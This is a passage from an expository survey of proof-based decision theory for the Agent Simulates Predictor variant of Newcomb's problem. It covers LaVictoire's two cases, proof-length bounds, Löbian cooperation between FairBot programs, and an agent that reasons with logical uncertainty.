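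Slepnev asked whether Omega wouldn't simply predict two-boxing, since the agent two-boxes if it expects Omega to predict one-boxing. Nesov answered that the threat applies only if the agent finds an unconditional proof within the M steps, which shouldn't happen. Omega is supposed to predict one-boxing, and the agent isn't supposed to find that out before it chooses.

#### Whether the agent can avoid finding out

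Dai was not satisfied with this answer, and reported that Slepnev wasn't either. If Omega predicts one-boxing, writing out its run step by step gives a proof that it does. An agent that checks every proof up to a sufficient length must find it. Dai couldn't see how the new rule would prevent this, except by making Omega predict two-boxing.

Nesov replied that the agent never searches that far. It chooses as soon as it finds the conditional proof, and M is very small compared with the number of steps the agent could run. Choosing this early might also let a weak Omega predict the agent. The proof by simulation exists, as Dai said, but it does no harm if the agent has already chosen.

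A proof that traces a program's run is also longer than it may seem, because each line has to describe the machine's memory as well as its current step, as a comment under *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out. A machine that has run for n steps may have written n symbols, so tracing its run in the obvious way can take on the order of n<sup>2</sup> symbols. For an Omega that runs for a million steps, that is about a trillion symbols. An agent that tries every string in order of length would take an enormously long time to get anywhere near a proof of that length.

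However, the agent may find a shorter proof much sooner. If Omega has found a proof that the agent one-boxes, the agent can prove that Omega expects one-boxing by quoting that proof and checking it, without tracing the rest of Omega's search. The agent must also choose before it finds this shorter proof.

A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* raised a further difficulty caused by the agent's usual check on proofs about its own action. If the agent uses the same proof system as Omega, this check would find any short proof that the agent one-boxes and make it two-box. The reader concluded that ASP can't be solved with short proofs.

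Slepnev replied that his Omega has a stronger proof system than the agent, so a fact may have a short proof in Omega's system and only a long one in the agent's. If the two systems are equally strong, Omega has to search for longer proofs than the agent's check covers, which is possible only if the check is short. An agent that used f(L) = 10<sup>L</sup> would protect itself so well that a weak Omega would have little chance of predicting it.

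#### Which parts of the world to protect

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are the "opponents" it should avoid predicting. He thought this could defeat the whole approach and was surprised that Nesov hadn't listed it among the open problems.

Nesov answered that he had collected several uses of one trick and had not proposed a complete decision algorithm. He suggested that an agent might apply the trick to all sorts of facts. The agent would keep itself from predicting an event outright, but could still predict the event on the assumption that the agent takes a particular action. Nesov thought this might be a good definition of gaining control over an event.

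The suggestion doesn't yet answer Dai's question. If the new rule only works once someone has told the agent which part of the world program is Omega, the agent loses the advantage of finding such connections for itself. If the agent applies the rule to every fact, someone has to show that the conditional proofs still work, which Nesov listed as an open problem. The LPP avoids the question, since the agent only has to limit its own running time.

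#### The missing proof

Nesov had not proved that Omega and the agent would both one-box. To find the intended payoffs, the agent has to prove early enough both that Omega expects one-boxing if the agent one-boxes and that Omega doesn't expect one-boxing if the agent two-boxes.

The statement about one-boxing looks manageable. If the agent returns 1 within some number of steps, a written record of its run proves that it one-boxes, and Omega will find this proof if it searches far enough. An agent that tracks its running time could reason this way, as it does in the LPP, although the number of strings Omega would have to search is vastly larger than the number of steps the agent takes.

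The statement about two-boxing is harder to prove, because the agent has to know that Omega won't prove something false, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a general proof of that. But Omega only searches proofs up to a limited length, so the agent only needs to rule out short contradictions. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* pointed to research showing that a system can prove it has no contradiction up to any given length, with a proof whose length is polynomial in that limit. If the agent searches exhaustively, finding this proof could take longer than Omega's search, and the agent would no longer decide early.

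Nesov listed the formal analysis of ASP as an open problem, and nobody appears to have published a proof of his proposal since. No title in LessWrong's list of posts on ASP mentions one. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) proves that an agent one-boxes in a related problem, but there the agent has stronger axioms than Omega, and Omega's search has no limit.

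## 2015: a predictor with weaker axioms and more time

In Slepnev's formal version of ASP, the agent had more computing power, Omega had stronger axioms, and the agent ended up with $1,000. In 2015, Patrick LaVictoire reversed this arrangement in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. His Omega reasons in PA with no limit on its proof search, while his agent reasons in ZFC but searches only proofs up to a fixed length. This agent one-boxes and finds the box full. When LaVictoire swaps the two proof systems and gives the agent the unlimited search, the agent two-boxes and finds the box empty.

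### The programs in Case 1

Omega goes through all PA proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that A() = 1, it stops and fills the opaque box. If it finds a proof that A() = 2, it stops and leaves the box empty.

The agent tries the four possible payoffs from best to worst, like the agent from Soares and Fallenstein that needed no separate check on its own action:

```
def A():
    for u in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
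        search all ZFC proofs of at most L symbols
        if one proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
            return a
    return 2
```

Here L is a limit on the length of a proof, and T is an upper limit on the number of steps the agent takes. T is much larger than L. If ZFC's alphabet has k symbols, each pass through the loop tries about k<sup>L</sup> strings, so T is at least that large. With ten symbols and L = 1,000, T is more than 10<sup>1,000</sup>.

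LaVictoire uses the letter N for both quantities, which obscures a small problem. He estimates that the length of the ZFC proof the agent needs is about the logarithm of the running time, or roughly the number of digits in T. But with ten symbols, T has more than L digits, so a proof that wrote T out in full would be too long for the agent to find. The proof can instead express T as a formula containing k<sup>L</sup>, which takes only as many digits as L has. When Omega's search is unlimited, the proof doesn't have to mention T.

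### What ZFC can prove about PA's predictions

The lemma behind both cases says that ZFC has a short proof of this statement:

*A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1.*

The lemma applies to any program A() that ZFC can easily prove halts with output 1 or 2. The agent above qualifies because its code consists of four searches with a fixed limit. The lemma's two directions hold for different reasons.

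**If A() = 1, then PA proves that A() = 1.** PA is complete for halting runs, meaning that it proves the output of every run that halts. ZFC can prove this about PA by induction on the number of steps in a run, and then apply it to A().

If PA proves that A() = 1, then A() = 1. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so anything PA proves about a program's output is true.

The same reasoning works for A() = 2. Both general theorems have ZFC proofs of fixed length, and applying them to A() only requires quoting the code of A() and the world program. That code mentions L, so the proof grows with the number of digits in L. Suppose the fixed part takes 100,000 symbols and the proof mentions L a thousand times. The proof then has about 107,000 symbols if L is 1,000,000, which fits within the limit, and about 105,000 if L is 10,000, which doesn't. The result therefore holds only when L is large enough, but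 raising L tenfold adds only one digit per mention.

### Case 1: the agent one-boxes and the box is full

The proof assumes that ZFC is consistent and that L is large enough for the agent to find the short proofs in the first two steps.

1. ZFC proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000". Suppose A() = 1. By the lemma, PA proves that A() = 1, so Omega's search will come to a proof of one-boxing. It can't come to a proof of two-boxing first, because PA is sound. Omega fills the box, and the agent takes only that box.
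2. ZFC proves "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Suppose A() = 2. Omega's search will come to a proof of two-boxing and can't come to a proof of one-boxing. Omega leaves the box empty, and the agent gets the $1,000 from the transparent box.
3. The agent finds nothing on its first pass. Suppose it found a proof that some action a pays $1,001,000. It would return a. The run would then have ended, so ZFC could prove A() = a by writing it out, and could conclude that U() = 1,001,000. But by steps 1 and 2, ZFC also proves that a pays $1,000,000 or $1,000. ZFC would be inconsistent.
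4. The agent one-boxes on its second pass, where it looks for $1,000,000. A proof that two-boxing pays this much would make it two-box, and ZFC would then prove both U() = 1,000,000 and U() = 1,000. So no such proof exists. The proof from step 1 does exist and is short enough, so the agent finds a proof for one-boxing and returns 1.
5. Omega fills the box. The agent has halted with output 1, so PA proves that A() = 1, and Omega eventually finds a proof. PA can't also prove that A() = 2, because ZFC proves everything PA does and is consistent.

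The agent gets $1,000,000 without ever calculating that the box is full. It proves only what Omega will do if the agent one-boxes and what Omega will do if the agent two-boxes, which is the kind of knowledge Nesov wanted his agent to have in 2012.

#### A search that finds nothing

LaVictoire also specifies that Omega leaves the box empty if it proves neither answer. No ordinary program can follow this instruction, because an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends. The problem doesn't arise in Case 1, because the agent halts, so PA proves one answer or the other and Omega's search finishes. If the agent ran forever, Omega might search forever too.

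#### How long Omega's proof is

LaVictoire estimated that PA could write out the agent's run in a number of steps proportional to the agent's running time, T. A comment on his post casts doubt on this by putting the size of such a record at around T<sup>2</sup> symbols. The commenter also wasn't sure that PA could get from each state of the machine to the next in a constant number of lines, but expected the total to be polynomial in T.

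Part of the difference is whether a proof is measured in lines or in symbols. Pudlak (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that a proof with few lines can still be very large, since a single line can contain an enormous formula. The number of symbols determines how long it takes to check the proof or to find it by exhaustive search.

Pudlak also gives a theorem that settles the commenter's question. Every fact that a computer can verify in polynomial time, given a suitable certificate, has a proof of polynomial length in Robinson arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA and has no induction axiom. A record of the agent's run is a certificate for its output, so A() = 1 has a proof of at most p(T) symbols, for some polynomial p.

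This makes no difference to an Omega with unlimited time, but it bounds the length of the proofs a finite Omega needs to search. Suppose Omega searches only PA proofs of at most M symbols. If M is at least p(T), Omega will find the proof, and ZFC can prove in advance that it will. The rest of the argument in Case 1 then holds, with every search finite.

Exhaustive search is a very inefficient way to make this prediction. With ten symbols and L = 1,000, the record of the run might have about 10<sup>2,000</sup> symbols, and trying every string of that length takes about 10<sup>10<sup>2,000</sup></sup> steps. Omega could learn the same thing by running the agent for at most T steps, so the Omega in Case 1 can foresee no more than one that runs a copy. LaVictoire's contribution is that the agent can still trust the forecast when it comes from a search for proofs, and this trust depends on the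 axioms.

### Case 2: the agent two-boxes and the box is empty

LaVictoire now gives Omega ZFC and the length limit L. Omega looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and leaves the box empty if it finds neither. The agent has PA and an unlimited search, and goes through the payoffs in the same order as before.

This agent needs a provability oracle, because its first pass would never end if there were no proof to find. Omega is an ordinary program that halts, so the lemma applies to Omega instead of the agent. Ω() = 1 means that Omega fills the box, and Ω() = 2 means that Omega leaves the box empty. ZFC has a short proof that PA proves whichever of these is true.

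ZFC can then prove that the agent two-boxes, by considering both possibilities.

**If Omega fills the box**, PA proves that Ω() = 1, and so that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent therefore finds a proof on its first pass. It can't be a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, because the agent would then one-box and, since PA is sound, get $1,001,000, but one-boxing never pays more than $1,000,000. So the agent two-boxes.

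**Suppose Omega leaves the box empty.** PA proves that Ω() = 2, so it also proves that two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent can't find a proof that either action pays more, because it would then take that action and, by PA's soundness, receive more than $1,000, which is impossible with the box empty. On its third pass, the agent finds the proof that two-boxing pays $1,000. It can't find a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000, because it would then one-box and receive nothing. So the agent two-boxes again.

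The argument is short even though the agent's search is unlimited, because it uses general facts about PA instead of tracing the search step by step. If L is large enough, Omega finds the argument. If ZFC is consistent, it can't also prove that the agent one-boxes, so Omega leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

This is Drescher's argument from 2010 with the gaps filled in. Slepnev commented that the case looked very similar to his own from 2011, and LaVictoire agreed. LaVictoire had written his post in a hurry and skipped the second half of the post he was quoting.

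### Which half of the lemma each step uses

LaVictoire cites the lemma as a whole. The following breakdown is a derivation from his two proofs and doesn't appear in the post.

| Step | PA proves the true output (completeness) | PA proves no false output (soundness) |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: if the agent one-boxes, the box is full | Omega's search reaches a proof of one-boxing | No proof of two-boxing comes first |
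| Case 1: if the agent two-boxes, the box is empty | Omega's search ends | Omega finds no proof of one-boxing |
| Case 2: the agent learns what is in the box | PA proves what Omega does | Not used |
| Case 2: the agent isn't misled about payoffs | Not used | PA's proofs about payoffs are true |

The step in the last row applies soundness to statements about payoffs, which the lemma does not cover. Only Case 1 uses the lemma's second direction, from "PA proves it" to "it is true".

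That direction also needs less than full soundness. Suppose PA proved that A() = 1 when in fact A() = 2. By completeness, PA would also prove that A() = 2, so it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it never proves the wrong output for a program that halts. The agent in Case 1 could therefore use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, instead of all of set theory. Slepnev's 2011 Omega had an axiom of this kind about the agent's system.

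Completeness, on the other hand, is easy to prove. PA can prove that if a program halts with a certain output, then PA proves that it does, and it can prove the same about ZFC. So an agent can know without stronger axioms that a predictor with enough time will find the right answer. It needs stronger axioms only to know that the predictor won't find a wrong answer first.

### Committing to the weaker axioms

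Suppose Omega could use ZFC but restricts itself to PA. If the agent halts and ZFC is consistent, both systems prove the same output, so with unlimited time Omega would predict just as accurately with PA and put the same amount in the box. By Pudlak's theorem, Omega could even drop PA's induction axiom and use Robinson arithmetic.

Omega's weaker axioms change what the agent can prove. If Omega used ZFC, step 1 of Case 1 would require the agent to rule out a ZFC proof of two-boxing when the agent one-boxes. The agent would need the consistency of ZFC to do this, and *consistency and pnp* (2020) notes that only a stronger theory can prove it. An agent could add the consistency of ZFC to its axioms, but then Omega could add the same axiom and the problem would return. One of them must therefore have weaker axioms, and in Case 1 it is Omega.

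The agent must also know that Omega uses only PA. It learns this from the world program, where Omega's code specifies its axioms. If the code allowed Omega to switch to ZFC when a PA search took too long, the agent would again have to trust ZFC, even if Omega never made the switch.

Limiting Omega to PA can make its predictions less accurate when the agent isn't an ordinary halting program. For example, if Slepnev's 2011 oracle agent searches for proofs in PA, an Omega limited to PA would never find a proof that the agent one-boxes, though such a proof exists in ZFC.

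#### The price in proof length

Even when PA can prove something, ZFC may have a far shorter proof. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. One example is the statement "PA has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googolplex of symbols", where a googolplex is 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup>. If PA had such a short proof, PA could also prove that the proof exists, and hence that the statement is false, so PA would be inconsistent. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it can prove the statement in a page or so. PA can also prove the statement by checking that no shorter string is a proof, but this takes more than a googolplex of symbols.

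Gödel's own claim was about a sequence of stronger and stronger systems. In first-order arithmetic, such as PA, general statements can only be about numbers. In second-order arithmetic they can also be about sets of numbers, in third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on. He claimed that each system could shorten some proofs in the one below by more than any given computable function allows. Samuel Buss gave the first publicly known proof almost sixty years later, in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994). He measured proofs by their number of steps, and the speed-up by that measure is unbounded.

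This also happens with extensions of PA that are weaker than ZFC. Pudlak gives a short argument, due to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, that adding any axiom PA can't prove shortens some proofs by more than any chosen computable function.

His results also show how much longer a predictor's proofs could be with weaker axioms. Let B() be a program that searches all PA proofs of up to n symbols for a contradiction. It returns 2 if it finds one and 1 if it doesn't. Proving that B() = 1 amounts to proving that PA has no contradiction of up to n symbols. A proof in ZFC can show that PA has no contradictions of any length and then substitute n, so its length grows only with the number of digits in n. In PA, the shortest proof has at least n<sup>ε</sup> symbols, for some fixed ε above zero, and at most a polynomial in n. If n is 10<sup>100</sup>, the ZFC proof only has to include a 101-digit number a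 few times. For large n, the PA proof is far longer than the ZFC proof, but still much shorter than a record of B()'s run, which has to cover about k<sup>n</sup> strings.

An Omega with a limited search could therefore predict B() in ZFC but fail in PA. However, PA can prove the output of any program that halts within T steps using at most p(T) symbols, so an Omega that can search all PA proofs up to that length will always find the output.

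### An agent with time to spare

The agent in Case 1 can have enough computing power to simulate Omega, as the agent in ASP does, as long as it doesn't use that power. Suppose the agent could run for R steps, enough to trace everything a finite Omega does, but its code stops the proof search at length L. The agent then takes at most T steps, and the length of PA's proof that it one-boxes depends on T, not on R. An Omega with M at least p(T) will find the proof and fill the box, even if R is far more steps than Omega could trace.

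Nesov's proposal for ASP lacked a way for the agent to know that Omega wouldn't prove a falsehood. Here the agent can know this, because ZFC proves in a few lines that PA proves no falsehoods. But the agent needs stronger axioms than Omega, and its designer has to choose L so that the search reaches the short proofs of the payoffs and stops before it can trace Omega's run.

If the agent keeps searching, the stronger axioms don't help. This argument isn't in LaVictoire's post, but it uses nothing new. Suppose L is large enough that a ZFC proof of at most L symbols can contain a complete record of a finite Omega's run.

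1. Suppose Omega fills the box. The agent proves this by tracing the run, so it proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and two-boxes on its first pass. But Omega fills the box only if it has found a PA proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent halts, so PA also proves that it two-boxes. PA would be inconsistent.
2. So Omega leaves the box empty. The agent proves this too, finds no proof of any payoff above $1,000, and takes both boxes.

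The agent gets $1,000, although it can prove that everything Omega proves is true. The same argument works if Omega's axioms are the same as the agent's or stronger, provided both systems are consistent. The agent's extra search is enough to lose it the million whenever Omega leaves the box empty by default.

Stronger axioms do affect Omega's accuracy. In the argument just given, Omega might leave the box empty just because it found no proof. If its default were to fill the box, an agent that traced it could take both boxes and get $1,001,000, as in the 2011 discussion. In Case 2, Omega has a proof that the agent two-boxes, so it leaves the box empty whatever its default.

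### A predictor that looks for one answer

Nesov's 2012 Omega looked only for a proof of one-boxing and assumed two-boxing if it found none. Suppose the Omega in Case 1 does the same, so the box is full exactly when PA proves that A() = 1. Omega can no longer find a proof of two-boxing first, because it isn't looking for one. Does the agent still have to know that PA is consistent?

The answer is no for LaVictoire's agent. The following derivation gives the agent PA instead of ZFC, with the same limit L. It assumes that PA is sound, but the agent doesn't have to prove this.

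- PA has a short proof of "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000". If A() = 1, then PA proves that A() = 1, so Omega finds a proof and fills the box. This uses only completeness, which PA can prove about itself.
- The agent finds no proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would two-box, and PA would prove that it two-boxes and gets $1,001,000. PA would then prove that Omega had found a PA proof of one-boxing. So PA would prove that PA proves both answers, and hence that PA is inconsistent. That is false, and PA is sound.
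- The agent finds no proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, or that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. Neither payoff is possible for that action, so acting on such a proof would make PA inconsistent.

On its second pass, the agent finds the proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it one-boxes. PA proves that the agent one-boxes, and Omega fills the box.

The agent never proves what two-boxing pays. To prove that it pays only $1,000, the agent would have to prove that Omega finds no proof of one-boxing, and for that it would need PA's consistency. LaVictoire's agent can skip that proof because it stops at the highest payoff it can prove for any action. Slepnev's oracle agent gives up unless it finds a payoff for every action, so an agent built that way would still have to trust Omega's axioms.

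The argument also works if Omega uses ZFC and the agent uses PA, assuming that ZFC is consistent. PA can prove that if the agent halts with output 1, then ZFC proves that it does. Under the one-answer rule, Omega therefore only has to search far enough, and doesn't have to use weaker axioms than the agent.

Under this rule, an Omega with no limit on its search never announces a result if the agent two-boxes, because it keeps looking for a proof of one-boxing. An Omega that looks for proofs of both answers always finishes when the agent halts. Giving the one-answer Omega a finite limit M of at least p(T) solves the problem, and the agent's proof stays short if M is written as a formula in the code.

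Case 2 has the same outcome under either rule. The ZFC argument that the agent two-boxes covers both a full and an empty box, so it doesn't depend on how Omega decides between them. Omega finds no proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty.

### The combinations

In the table, one program "outlasts" the other if its search is long enough to include a complete record of the other's run. Omega leaves the box empty unless it proves that LaVictoire's agent one-boxes. His post proves the results for Case 1 and Case 2 in the third column. The other results follow from the derivations above.

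| Which search outlasts the other | Whose axioms are stronger | Omega looks for either answer | Omega looks only for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's | The agent's (Case 1) | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | One-boxes, $1,000,000 |
| Omega's | Omega's, or both the same | Unproved | One-boxes, $1,000,000 |
| The agent's | Omega's (Case 2) | Two-boxes, $1,000 | Two-boxes, $1,000 |
| The agent's | The agent's, or both the same | Two-boxes, $1,000 | Two-boxes, $1,000 |
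| Neither | Either | Unproved | Unproved |

In the second row, the agent can't use the proof from Case 1 because it can't rule out a mistaken proof of two-boxing. It may find no useful payoff and two-box by default, but showing this would require excluding every other short proof it might find.

The last row covers searches of similar length. If both programs search proofs of up to a million symbols, neither can write out the other's run in a proof that short, so each can predict the other only through a shorter, general argument. The proofs above don't establish whether such an argument exists.

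### Whether two-boxing is a mistake in Case 2

A comment on LaVictoire's post suggests that the agent in Case 2 may be right to two-box. The agent reasons in PA and can't prove that ZFC is consistent. For all it can prove, Omega's system might prove anything, including that a two-boxer will one-box. Leaving $1,000 behind when facing such a predictor might be unreasonable. The same is true in Slepnev's 2011 model, where the agent's system couldn't prove that Omega's system was consistent.

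The comment adds the reservation that the agent has calculated what Omega does, and so isn't in doubt about it. If the agent only lacked grounds for trusting Omega, one might expect it to prove nothing about what one-boxing pays, or to prove both $0 and $1,000,000 spuriously. Instead it proves that one-boxing pays $0 and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

The table gives two more reasons to doubt the excuse. In the fourth row, an agent that can prove Omega's axioms sound still two-boxes if it traces Omega's run. In the second row, an agent that can't prove Omega's axioms consistent one-boxes when Omega looks only for that answer and can run longer than the agent. So knowing that Omega is trustworthy isn't enough to earn the million, and it isn't always necessary. In each case, the agent spoils the result if it works out what is in the box before it chooses.

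### The same two cases with oracles

LaVictoire's first post compares a limited proof search with an unlimited one, so one side is an ordinary program and the other needs an oracle. In a follow-up, he gives the two sides oracles of different strengths. Jessica Taylor had the idea, and LaVictoire wrote it up from a list of topics kept by Benja Fallenstein.

The follow-up relies on Π<sub>1</sub> statements, which have the form "every number n has property φ", where a program can check φ for any given n. "H never halts" is one, since it means that for every n, H hasn't halted after n steps. PA + Π<sub>1</sub> is PA with every true Π<sub>1</sub> statement added as an axiom. No program can list its axioms, because that would require determining which programs never halt. An ordinary halting oracle can check whether a given Π<sub>1</sub> statement is true, but deciding what the system proves takes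 a second-level oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle.

In the new Case 1, the agent has an oracle for what ZFC proves, and Omega has a second-level oracle for what PA + Π<sub>1</sub> proves. The agent's code queries its oracle a fixed number of times, each time to check whether ZFC proves a particular statement. A "no" amounts to a Π<sub>1</sub> statement, because it means that no number encodes such a proof. The agent's choice therefore depends on which of several Π<sub>1</sub> statements are true.

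By the new lemma, ZFC proves that any combination of Π<sub>1</sub> statements using "and", "or" and "not" is true if and only if PA + Π<sub>1</sub> proves it. If the combination is true, PA + Π<sub>1</sub> can prove it because each true Π<sub>1</sub> statement in it is already an axiom, and each false one has a counterexample that PA can check. In the other direction, ZFC proves that PA + Π<sub>1</sub> is sound, because PA's axioms are true and the added axioms are true by definition.

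The rest of the proofs work much as before. In Case 1, Omega predicts correctly, ZFC proves that it does, and the agent one-boxes for $1,000,000. In the finite version, ruling out misleading payoffs required only that ZFC be consistent, because the agent's entire run could be written out in ZFC. Now the run includes "no" answers from the oracle, which ZFC can't confirm, so the proof has to assume that ZFC is sound. In Case 2, LaVictoire swaps the oracles and systems. ZFC then proves that the agent two-boxes whatever Omega does, and Omega leaves the box empty.

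LaVictoire describes ZFC as having the stronger axioms and PA + Π<sub>1</sub> the stronger computation, but these two kinds of strength are harder to separate than in the finite version. "ZFC is consistent" is a Π<sub>1</sub> statement, so if it is true, it is an axiom of PA + Π<sub>1</sub>, while ZFC can't prove it. The agent in the new Case 2 can therefore prove that Omega's system is consistent, which the agent in the first post couldn't do, but it still takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

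## After 2015: when the agent cannot prove the predictor sound

In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent that won the million had stronger axioms than Omega, so it could prove that Omega's forecasts were reliable. If Omega's axioms are at least as strong as the agent's, the agent has no such proof. It might manage without one, or it might treat the consistency of Omega's axioms as probable or learn from experience that Omega is usually right. An agent with more computing power than Omega must also avoid working out the forecast and then acting on it.

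### Programs that cooperate by proof

In 2012, while looking for a way to solve ASP, Nesov pointed to the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. A program can cooperate safely if it does so only with exact copies of itself, but adding a comment to one copy, or rewriting it in another programming language, makes both defect.

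*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they seem bound to defect because each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got this right at first, and that he hadn't either.

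The reason is Löb's theorem. Whenever PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", PA also proves P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves "if PA proves A, then B" and "if PA proves B, then A".
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately. Both programs then find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate.
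3. PA can carry out step 2, so it proves "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code or even the same axioms. One FairBot might add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These axioms contradict each other, but the argument uses only PA, and both systems prove everything PA proves.

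#### Löb's theorem with short proofs

The original FairBot searches proofs of unlimited length, so no computer can run it. Critch's version, FairBot<sub>k</sub>, searches only proofs of at most k symbols. Analyzing this version requires a form of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

Suppose a statement has a proof of at most k symbols. The system can check that proof, and so can prove that the statement has one. Let E(k) be a number of symbols that is always enough for this second proof. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot<sub>k</sub> cooperates with its copy". Critch's theorem also uses a computable function f that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. It says that if the system proves, for all k,

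*if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true,*

then there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k.

FairBot<sub>k</sub> satisfies the premise with f(k) = k, because it is programmed to cooperate whenever it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. It therefore cooperates with its copy for all large k, as long as E(c log k) grows more slowly than k. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed proof system, in which case E(c log k) grows only about as fast as log k. He also requires that the system can write the number k in about log k symbols and that it allows abbreviations, so a proof has to spell out a long number or formula only once.

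The logarithm comes from the proof. Critch picks a length g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). He then constructs a self-referential statement ψ(k): "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k) is true."

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof that short. The system can then prove, in E(g(k)) symbols, that ψ(k) has such a proof.
2. Combining that with the proof of ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k). For large k, it has fewer than f(k) symbols.
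3. By the theorem's premise, p(k) is true. This is what ψ(k) claims would follow, so ψ(k) is true for every large k.
4. Steps 1 to 3 form a single general proof with a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, most of them the digits of k. For large k, the result has fewer than g(k) symbols.
5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) is true.

A second theorem covers two different programs with different search limits. Each program must extend its search by an amount G(ℓ) that depends on the length ℓ of its opponent's code. If E(k) is proportional to k, then G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² satisfies Critch's conditions and adds 7,000,000 symbols for a 1,000-symbol opponent. Two such programs cooperate whenever both limits exceed some threshold, even if one limit is far larger than the other.

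#### A predictor that works like FairBot

Barasz and colleagues consider the Prisoner's Dilemma with shared source code analogous to Newcomb's problem. The two problems are especially close if Omega looks only for a proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty when it finds none. Omega then works like FairBot, except that it fills the box instead of cooperating.

Suppose the agent also works like FairBot, one-boxing if it proves that the box is full and two-boxing otherwise. Then Omega fills the box and the agent one-boxes, by the same argument as for two FairBots. Doing whatever Omega predicts didn't guarantee the million in the 2011 problem, but it does with this Omega, because Löb's theorem rules out the case where Omega predicts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes.

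Critch's second theorem implies that in ASP the agent can search for far longer proofs than Omega and still get the million. Both programs' limits on proof length must be above the threshold, and Omega must extend its search to allow for the length of the agent's code. Omega doesn't have to trace the agent's long search, because the proof that the agent one-boxes is short and general. Neither program has to prove that the other's axioms are sound.

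However, the FairBot-like agent one-boxes because its code tells it to, not because it has compared payoffs. The Löbian argument fails for a payoff-maximizing agent. Let P be the statement that Omega fills the box and the agent one-boxes. If the agent found a short proof of P, it would know that the box was full and that two-boxing paid $1,001,000, so it would take both boxes, making P false. Its code therefore implies that if P has a short proof, then P is false, whereas Löb's theorem requires that if P has a short proof, then P is true. The proof-based agent that won against a one-answer Omega with equal axioms avoided this problem by choosing before it learned what was in the box, but it needed an Omega that could run longer than it did.

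The argument also relies on Omega looking for only one answer. Otherwise the earlier difficulty returns, because PA can't prove that an unlimited search won't find a mistaken proof of two-boxing first.

A causal decision theorist can object to FairBot's choice to cooperate. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so each program would seem to do better by printing "defect". He answers that no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, so no program can get the extra payoff for doing so. The causal theorist may reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that this makes FairBot a good program to build but doesn't make its final act rational.

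#### Leaving the $1,000 for nothing

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it could defect without penalty. Similarly, the FairBot-like agent leaves $1,000 behind when Omega fills the box for every agent.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot and with its own copies, but defect against a program that always cooperates. It cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it, and a second proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It looks for the second proof in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom because, to prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, it must rule out a mistaken PA proof that this program cooperates, and PA alone can't do that.

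An agent built like PrudentBot would one-box if Omega fills the box only for predictable one-boxers, and two-box if Omega fills the box for everyone. But to choose this way, it has to determine how Omega would treat a different program in its place. This requires information about where its own code appears in the world program, which Slepnev's agents were meant to discover for themselves.

### Giving the stronger axioms a probability

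An agent can have good reasons to believe that Omega's axioms are consistent even if it can't prove it. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. Alex Mennen proposed an agent that takes such beliefs into account. It has a "logical uncertainty engine", a component that assigns probabilities to statements that the agent has neither proved nor refuted. The agent then proceeds as follows:

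1. Early enough for Omega to simulate this part of its reasoning, the agent considers each action it could take.
2. It uses the engine to estimate the expected payoff given that it takes that action.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

For example, suppose the engine assigns a 99% probability to Omega's axioms being consistent, and that Omega predicts correctly if they are. The agent can then treat Omega as a predictor that is right at least 99% of the time, so the agent one-boxes.

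#### Two-boxing as evidence of inconsistency

This reasoning uses the same 99% for both actions. Mennen's agent uses probabilities conditional on its action, which may differ between the two. One commenter worried that the agent might treat two-boxing as evidence that Omega's axioms were inconsistent.

Mennen worked through how this could happen. Suppose Omega always fills the box if its axioms are inconsistent. The agent expects to choose sensibly, and two-boxing is foolish if the axioms are consistent. So when the agent considers the case where it two-boxes, the most likely explanation may be that the axioms are inconsistent and the box is full. Two-boxing then seems to pay $1,001,000.

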